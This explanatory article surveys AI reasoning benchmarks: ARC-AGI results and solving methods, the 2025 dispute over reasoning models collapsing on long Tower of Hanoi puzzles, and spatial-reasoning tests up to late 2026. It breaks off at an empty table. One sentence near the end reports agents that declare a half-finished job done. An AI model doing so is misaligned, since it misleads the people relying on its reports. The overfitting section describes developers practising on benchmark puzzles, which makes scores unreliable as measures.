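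But OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The foundation publishes those puzzles for that purpose, and none of them reappears in the hidden set. Still, the foundation had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it contributed. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort. It was a different model with a different amount of compute, so the drop from the preview's 75.7% doesn't show how much the training helped either.

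A second reservation is that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 was weaker evidence of flexible reasoning than it appeared. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries to the 2020 contest, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force search. By December 2024 a large pool of low-compute contest programs could together score 81%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning. o3 had the advantage of achieving its score as a single general-purpose model, but even at its high-compute setting it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward.

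### Harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2

On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, which kept its predecessor's grids, ten colours and two attempts but had more complicated rules. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver must place them in order. Some puzzles have a rule that changes with the context, and others contain symbols whose meaning the solver must learn from the examples.

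Extra steps especially hurt brute-force search. A program with 100 basic operations to choose from must test 100 candidates for a one-step rule, 10,000 for a two-step rule and 100 million for a four-step rule. Extra steps also hurt a language model that makes occasional mistakes, because errors compound, as Dziri and colleagues argued about long calculations.

ARC-AGI-2 also addressed a gradual leak of information about the private test puzzles. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 had used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them. From each score, a team could learn a little about which changes to its program helped. ARC-AGI-2 has separate semi-private and private sets of 120 puzzles each, and ARC Prize matched them so that people's average accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than one percentage point.

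To measure how hard the puzzles were for people, the foundation paid 407 participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct puzzle. They took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average. *ARC-AGI-3* later estimated about 5 minutes for the same puzzles, nearly twice as long and ten times its estimate for the older test. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles made a clear difference to how well participants did, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special training.

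Early model scores were close to zero. These are semi-private results as of 14 May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7, 8,000 tokens of reasoning | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest system | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, 2020 contest program | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise, so the table doesn't meaningfully rank the models on the harder test. In December 2024, Chollet guessed that o3 might score under 30% on that test even with a lot of computing power. The released model scored about 3% at medium effort.

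### Training on one puzzle at a time

The best contest entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training. A language model normally answers every question with the same weights, the numbers set during training. In test-time training, the system adjusts those weights for each new puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples.

Three examples are very little to train on, so teams make altered copies. Rotating and reflecting a whole puzzle gives eight versions of it, which turns three pairs of grids into 24, and swapping the colours gives many more. The copies are still valid puzzles because the rule changes in the same way for every pair. If objects fall downwards in the original, they all move left in the version turned a quarter clockwise. The system hides one output grid, predicts it from the other pairs, and changes its weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times specialises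 it for that one puzzle. It then predicts the answer to the real test grid, often from several rotated or recoloured versions, and keeps the answer they agree on most. For the next puzzle, it starts again from the original weights.

The team NVARC won the 2025 contest in this way, scoring 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. It had first built a large collection of artificial puzzles by breaking known ones into concepts and combining these in new ways. According to NVIDIA, the final models then only had to recognise and adapt patterns, without a full search for a program. Other teams made artificial puzzles on a similar scale. One team trained a fairly small model, with about 200 million parameters, on more than 2.3 million of them (*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026). The contest allowed four mid-range graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle.

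The runners-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a model that starts with a blank grid, proposes values for the missing cells and then repeatedly improves its guess, instead of writing the answer from left to right. They also changed the model to track each token's position by row and column instead of by its place in a line, which addresses the problem that vertically adjacent cells lie far apart in a sequence of digits.

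Some systems used no language at all. Hu and colleagues' vision network, which scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, also trained on each puzzle at test time. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, improved its answer in up to 16 rounds and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC had only 76,000 parameters and no earlier training. It spent about 20 minutes on each puzzle, searching for the most compact description of the grids, and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports 44% on the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that a solver can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without training on text, but that performance drops sharply when puzzles combine several rules.

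### Program search and refinement loops

Another approach is to search for an explicit rule, usually written as a short computer program. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Newer systems use a language model to write the programs and improve them in a refinement loop. The system runs each program on the examples, compares the results with the correct outputs and uses the differences to correct the program.

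In the made-up puzzle from the first section, where the large shape stays and the single cell disappears, the cell is red in the first example, blue in the second and orange in the test grid.

| Round | Proposed rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erase red cells | Correct | Wrong, the blue cell remains | Not tried |
| 2 | Erase red and blue cells | Correct | Correct | Wrong, nothing disappears |
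| 3 | Erase the smallest shape | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The system cannot check its answer to the test grid, so a loop that stopped at the first rule to fit both examples would stop in round 2 and submit the wrong grid. One remedy is to collect many rules that fit and submit the most common outputs. Another is to prefer the shortest rule, because a list of colours to erase would have to grow with every new example.

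*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for the rules that best compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Public puzzles are the weaker test because developers can look at them while they work. But Case and Danger's combination of AlexNot and NVARC's system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score, so the two methods probably solve partly different puzzles.

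Having a language model write the programs did not guarantee success. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on this approach, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, or about two puzzles. Comparing a program's output with the expected output can help a loop correct a rule that is nearly right, but it helps little when every proposal is far off, so the quality of the underlying model matters a great deal.

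ARC Prize (2025) reported on 5 December 2025 that the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq put a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score by 23 points to 54%, at about $31 per puzzle, or 38 times the price. Poetiq said the same method worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost.

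Reasoning models also do some of this checking without outside software. While working on one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 detected that its solution broke a constraint and looked for alternatives. An outside loop checks more strictly because it can run a program and test whether the output matches. By the end of December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had caught up with Poetiq's system, scoring 54.2%, and GPT-5.2's ordinary reasoning mode scored 52.9%, according to OpenAI figures that IntuitionLabs collected.

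### Above 90% in 2026

In 2026 the best models solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, includes these scores:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
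| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Ten entries in the full list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer separate the best models. These entries may all be failing the same item, perhaps an ambiguous one. On ARC-AGI-2, frontier models score far above the average person, who solved about two thirds of the test grids.

Smaller models have improved less evenly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, close to the human average, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% in August. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October, solved 74.0% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 23.5% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the same month, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, about what o3 had scored a year and a half earlier.

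Contest entries also caught up, under much tighter conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private set, bars internet access and limits computing. The internet ban rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their owners' servers. ARC Prize's general rules for 2026 also required teams to publish their code before receiving their private scores.

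The foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

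Few people seem to have expected this so soon. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the prize's accuracy target was mostly a matter of engineering, but that doing so cheaply still required new scientific ideas. Either researchers found those ideas within the year, or engineering achieved more than Chollet and colleagues expected.

### Practice and the hidden test sets

In December 2025 the ARC Prize foundation offered a less flattering explanation for the rise in scores, saying it believed that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A hidden test usually exposes overfitting, because a model that has learned its training examples too closely does badly on anything else. But the hidden ARC puzzles resemble the public ones so much that heavy practice on the public ones improves the score on both. The foundation could not tell whether developers had done this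 deliberately or how many points the practice had added.

Its evidence was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. The code is arbitrary, so it must have been in the model's training data, but public programs, papers and websites about ARC all use it, and a developer that collected text from the web would include it unintentionally. OpenAI's statement about o3's training is more direct evidence that at least one developer trained a model on the puzzles.

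Knowing the colours could itself help a model. A solver that treats 3 as green has less reason to try rules such as "keep the shape with the higher number", which people would never consider. Its guesses would then be closer to a human's, without the colours giving away any answers.

Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the gains. The semi-private puzzles could have leaked, but companies have never received the private set, on which Chen's offline system scored 91.25%. The two sets are about equally hard for people, so scores above 90% are evidently possible without leaked answers. Teams also saw only their semi-private scores during the contest, so they got much less of the feedback that had weakened the older test.

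Chen's result does not rule out practice on similar puzzles, because contest teams practise too. Comparing the two tests gives a better argument against the strongest form of the overfitting claim. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which use the same digits, colours and layout. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 94.5% and 60.4%, still a gap of 34 points. Familiarity with the format therefore cannot be enough to solve the harder puzzles. Practice on millions of artificial puzzles with several interacting rules might help much more, and the published scores do not show whether the gains came from such practice or from a general improvement in reasoning.

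The foundation accepted that progress had been real. It said reasoning models could now adapt to tasks some distance from what they had learned, provided their training covered the general area. It believed people do not have this restriction, and it designed the ARC-AGI-3 games partly to test for it. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence divides by experience, so the amount of practice matters even when every answer is correct. The volunteers who solved two thirds of the test grids had started with a short tutorial on how to use the screen.

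## 2025: the dispute over reasoning collapse on longer puzzles

By 2025, reasoning models were getting better at grid puzzles, which have short answers. In June of that year, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles whose solutions got longer while the rules stayed the same. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size and suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied that the tests required impossibly long answers and, in some cases, solutions that did not exist.

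### Four puzzles of adjustable length

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or by jumping over one checker of the other colour, never backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
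| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a required stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use tools. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator replayed the moves. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

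On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. They failed much sooner in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and usually made its first mistake around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues thought this was probably because longer River Crossing solutions are rare on the web.

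Two other findings attracted attention. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini. The researchers also put a solving algorithm in the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This is surprising, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. The Hanoi result is stronger evidence, because the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, and a model following it still had to try moves and undo the ones that led to dead ends.

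Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that even the newest reasoning models could not reliably reason about problems outside their training distribution. He saw the results as support for Kambhampati, whose group had found that o1-preview did much worse on Mystery Blocksworld than on the plain version.

### The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution

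To move n discs, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the lowest possible number of moves, then:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. In general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper, counted about 10 tokens per move. The last three columns below use Dziri and colleagues' compounding formula to give the chance of a perfect answer at three levels of accuracy.

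| Discs | Moves | Tokens | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disc puzzles and 8% of eight-disc puzzles. Its accuracy on each move is the same in both cases, although the drop in solved puzzles looks like a sudden collapse on a graph.

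Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a perfect run falls to one half. If p is the accuracy per step, then:

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete tasks ten times as long, although in Tower of Hanoi that is only about three more discs.

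DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account fairly well. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles, or less than one in 25 attempts, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the model collapsed at nine discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit less well. At a constant error rate, its first mistake should come at about the same point in any long puzzle, but it sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs and went wrong before move 50 with 12, so larger puzzles probably also made each move harder.

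*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea more directly by keeping the puzzle at 10 discs and having models write only the first c moves. The discs had random labels, so a memorised solution would not have worked. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, following the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. A larger puzzle can't explain this collapse, but causes other than accumulated errors could produce a similar curve.

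Some critics blamed the collapse on randomness in how software picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues turned that randomness off for R1, and the model collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but not slips, because a model can miscalculate without randomness.

### Answers that were too long to write

Lawsen's reply, dated 10 June 2025, was widely shared. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Its objections still need answers, and one turned out to be right.

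Lawsen argued that the models ran out of tokens, or expected to. At 10 tokens per move, a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. Twelve discs may also have been too many, since the prompt told models to include complete move lists in their reasoning, and there would not have been enough tokens to repeat the list in the answer. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised version of their paper.

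But this can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the whole answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. In one replication posted online, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that models usually made a wrong move early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Shortened answers may account for some failures on the largest puzzles, but not for illegal moves near the beginning.

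Later experiments also gave evidence against the length explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi. No answer was cut off, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs, often moving the same discs back and forth without breaking any rules.

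Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the models were limited by their reasoning as well as by output length. Their experiment is good evidence against the length explanation, but it doesn't separate poor reasoning from occasional mistakes. Splitting 255 moves into short requests still leaves 255 chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake ruins the solution. The looping is better evidence of a planning problem, because a player who knows the method but occasionally makes mistakes would make an illegal or wrong move, and would be unlikely to keep undoing their own progress.

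### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three seats while adding more pairs, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. The researchers left these cases out of the revised paper. They maintain that the main finding stands, because most models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

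Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and giving the model 10 attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failure that Shojaee and colleagues saw. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, even though those puzzles are far shorter than the 100-pair ones.

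With a four-seat boat, the solver can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, and the routine gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With five pairs and three seats, there is no such routine and few sequences work, so the solver has to search for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently produce a long solution when the pattern was simple, but was much less reliable at a short one that needed search.

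### Writing a program for the puzzle

Lawsen's third objection was that listing moves is a poor way to find out whether a model understands the puzzle. Asked for a program in the language Lua that solves the 15-disc version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen called the test preliminary and ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The result is easy to believe, though, because the whole method takes five lines. In Python it looks like this:

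```
def hanoi(n, start, end, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, end)
        print("Move disc", n, "from", start, "to", end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, end, start)
```

Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan disagreed with their reading of the results and pointed out that models can show strategic problem-solving in other ways, such as generating code.

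The exam comparison is weaker than it first appears. A student who can explain integration and do ten examples has shown understanding, and if a teacher then set a thousand examples and failed anyone who made one mistake, the exam would mostly test concentration. But Shojaee and colleagues are right that a familiar program could come from memory. Lawsen's test shows that the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi, but not whether they could have worked out the solution themselves.

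### Knowing, executing and discovering a procedure

The dispute conflated three abilities: knowing a procedure, carrying it out over many steps without error, and inventing it. Someone who knows how to do long division may still make a mistake when dividing a 500-digit number. Inventing long division without having seen it is harder still, and has little to do with how many digits a person can work through without error.

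For Tower of Hanoi, the evidence suggests that the models failed mainly at carrying out the steps. They could write a program to solve the puzzle, and they did no better when the prompt included the algorithm, which should have helped if their problem had been finding the method. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether careful execution is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues thought it was, and doubted that a model that could not reliably carry out steps on its own could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Sinha and colleagues thought that researchers had mistaken failures of execution for failures to reason.

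To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. They then gave the models a series of words and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, got the first step right almost every time. But with one word per turn, its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Some of the decline came from the model's own earlier errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, ordinary models, including larger ones, made more mistakes afterwards. Qwen3's reasoning versions did not, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh.

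Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one answer. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. It would probably make more mistakes in Hanoi, because tracking discs is harder than adding numbers, which can be done in any order.

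Execution also has parts that can fail separately, such as choosing a move and recording the new board. *LEAD* (2026) examined the errors of OpenAI's o4-mini on two of the Apple puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, most errors were wrong moves. In Checker Jumping, the model usually went wrong by writing down the new board incorrectly after choosing a correct move, especially when there was a long row of identical checkers. Hanoi discs are numbered, which makes them easier to copy, and the study suggests that numbering the checkers might help.

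If slips cause the collapse, checking each step should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that has separate runs of a language model vote on each move. It solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. This is strong evidence that the collapse at eight discs was not a limit on what software built from language models can do. However, the result depended partly on the system around the model, and the method for solving Hanoi was already well known.

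None of these Hanoi experiments shows whether a model can discover a procedure. ARC-AGI-2 is a better test of that because the solver has to find each rule. The best models had nearly solved it by November 2026.

### Longer puzzles in 2026

Results from 2026 support the critics on the main point, that the collapse did not reveal a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Newer models can solve larger puzzles before they start to fail, and some now produce correct plans hundreds of steps long. But Shojaee and colleagues were right that models went wrong well before they reached their token limits, and most models that have to write out every move still fail on very long puzzles.

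Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat of the Apple tests in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both handled River Crossing well at every level, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other three models often failed from the second level. In Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 coped with the fourth level. Every model failed Checker Jumping at the highest levels, though GPT-5 Pro got further than the others before failing.

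Utsho and colleagues concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, arguing that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually rather than abruptly. Their own formula for Tower of Hanoi weakens this argument, because it compounds errors over 2ⁿ − 1 moves and so predicts a sharp drop even for a solver with a sound method.

Results on Blocks World have changed the most. In the Apple tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of puzzles with four blocks and almost none with 30. Corrêa and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 45 new Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks and no tools, and it solved 34, against 29 for the strongest conventional planner. They accepted any valid plan and allowed any number of stacks, whereas the Apple version had three stacks and, as Lawsen noted, a prompt that originally asked for the shortest solution. But the new problems were so much larger that the different rules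 alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The model's reasoning shows that it often handled such long plans by moving every block onto the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, a well-known method that needs many moves but little search. It did worse in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. It solved 15 of 45 problems, while the same planner solved 22. So by 2026 there was still a gap between carrying out a routine and searching for a solution, though it was smaller than the one Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown in River Crossing.

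There appear to be no published Tower of Hanoi scores for the GPT-6 models, with or without code. Models from early 2025 could already write a program to solve the puzzle, so its length should not stop a newer model that can run the program.

Long tasks can remain hard even for models that can run programs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 jobs that involve typing commands into a computer. In many runs, the model kept making progress for a long time but never finished the job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, describes models that lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. According to the survey, nobody yet knows how much of this depends on the model and how much on its harness.

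Some of these failures are planning mistakes, which more careful execution would not prevent. In a test in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to use a robot arm to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the arm's way to the bowl.

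## 2025 and 2026: spatial reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the cabinet drawer was spatial, because the model had apparently not worked out where the drawer would be once it was open. Researchers test spatial reasoning with grids, photographs, videos and simulated robots, and in late 2026 the results varied greatly by format. The best models matched people on questions about flat layouts but failed more than half of the tasks in which a robot had to handle objects.

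### The stages of a spatial task

A spatial task has four stages. The solver sees what is there, builds a mental layout of where each thing is, transforms that layout, and acts on the result. Transforming the layout can mean rotating an object, switching to another viewpoint, or folding a flat pattern into a box.

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a game level in which the model receives a word for each square, such as "wall" or "floor". In the map of that level below, # is a wall, a dot is floor, P is the player, K is a key and E is an exit that stays locked until the player has the key.

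```
    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
0   # # # # # # # # # #
1   # . . . # . . . . #
2   # . # . # . # # . #
3   # P # . K . # . . #
4   # . # # # . # . . #
5   # . . . # . # . . #
6   # # # . # . # . . #
7   # . . . # . . . . #
8   # . # # # # # E . #
9   # # # # # # # # # #
```

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. The player goes up two squares, right two, down two and right one to reach the key, then right one, down four, right two and down one to the exit. One mistake at any stage is enough to spoil it:

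| Stage | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Placing the player in column 3 instead of column 1 | The player moves right, towards the key, and hits a wall |
| Building the layout | Missing the wall at row 4, column 3 | The player takes the lower route, which looks just as short, into a dead end |
| Transforming | Forgetting that the map's right is on the left of someone walking down the map | A robot at the bottom of column 5 turns right and faces a wall |
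| Acting | Going one square too far along row 7 | The player ends up beside the exit |

The transforming mistake can happen to a robot that takes commands such as "turn right" and "go forward", but not in the game itself, where "right" always means the right of the map.

### Finding a way across a grid

Jiwatode and colleagues wrote three games of their own in General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a framework with more than 100 simple two-dimensional games. They designed the three so that navigation would matter more than complicated rules. In the easiest game, the player only has to reach the exit. The second adds a key, and the hardest has red and blue keys with matching doors. Each game has five levels, on grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10.

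The study, from July 2026, tested only small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Across all models and settings, they won an average of about 33% of runs in the easiest game, 24% in the key game and 17% in the hardest. The win rate fell from about 40% to 12% across the levels.

To test the seeing stage alone, the researchers put the player on random empty squares and asked the models for the player's coordinates. The smallest model failed entirely, and the larger ones gave the exact square more often but still did poorly. Written reasoning brought the guesses closer to the right square but did not consistently make them exact. It helped far more with winning, raising the win rate by about 51 percentage points in the easiest game and by 28 and 27 points in the other two. So a model can often find its way without being able to state its exact position. Giving coordinates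 also requires counting rows and columns, which models are separately weak at.

The models did better and took less time per move when they planned five or ten moves at a time instead of one. A written description of the game's causes and effects improved the average win rate only slightly, though it helped the largest model more. Knowing the rules was therefore probably not the main difficulty.

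### A whole path or one step at a time

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) directly compares the two ways of answering. In its test, Spatial-Gym, the solver draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an end, and the line can't cross itself. Symbols in the grid add rules. For example, the line must pass through every dot and separate stones of different colours. People working step by step on a screen solved 98.0% of these puzzles.

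The researchers gave 500 puzzles to eight open-weight models, none of them frontier models. In one setting, the model wrote out the whole path at once. In another, it chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, seeing the updated grid and its path so far before each choice. A third setting also let it undo moves.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did best in the step-by-step setting, solving 16.0%. The reported differences between settings imply that it solved about 21.6% when it wrote the whole path at once and about 10.2% when it could undo moves. Weaker models instead gained 2.3 to 5.4 points from moving step by step. More than half of the failures in the whole-path setting came from badly formed answers, and the list of legal moves prevents most of those.

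Kaesberg and colleagues think that choosing single moves draws a strong model's attention away from the overall route. They also mention contamination, since a model that had memorised solutions in one format might be unable to use them in another. A simpler possibility is that a model writing a whole path can revise it before answering, whereas a model that has already moved cannot take the move back. If so, being able to undo moves should have helped, but GPT-OSS rarely undid any. Its total number of moves was typically only about 1.2 times the length of its final path. With undoing allowed, it reached the end of 94% of the puzzles instead of 85%, but it broke the rules more often along the way.

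People also spent up to 13 times as long on hard puzzles as on easy ones. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but their paths barely lengthened, even though harder puzzles need longer paths. On the hardest level, almost every attempt failed. The results are good evidence about open models in spring 2026 but weaker evidence about the best models of the time, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was by then solving planning problems hundreds of steps long.

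### Rooms in photographs and video

Three tests from 2024 and 2025 require models to work out a spatial layout from photographs or video, whereas a grid provides the layout. VSI-Bench uses videos to test how well models judge distances, directions, sizes and routes. MindCube shows a scene from a few positions and includes questions about the whole scene. MMSI-Bench questions require comparing several images.

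Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, ran parts of all three on ten models in October 2026. They call their collection the Embodied Agent Arena. It has 1,000 cases from 33 sources, of which 220 test spatial reasoning. The models could write Python code and inspect the images more closely. This table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that five of the models answered correctly:

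| Source and task | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
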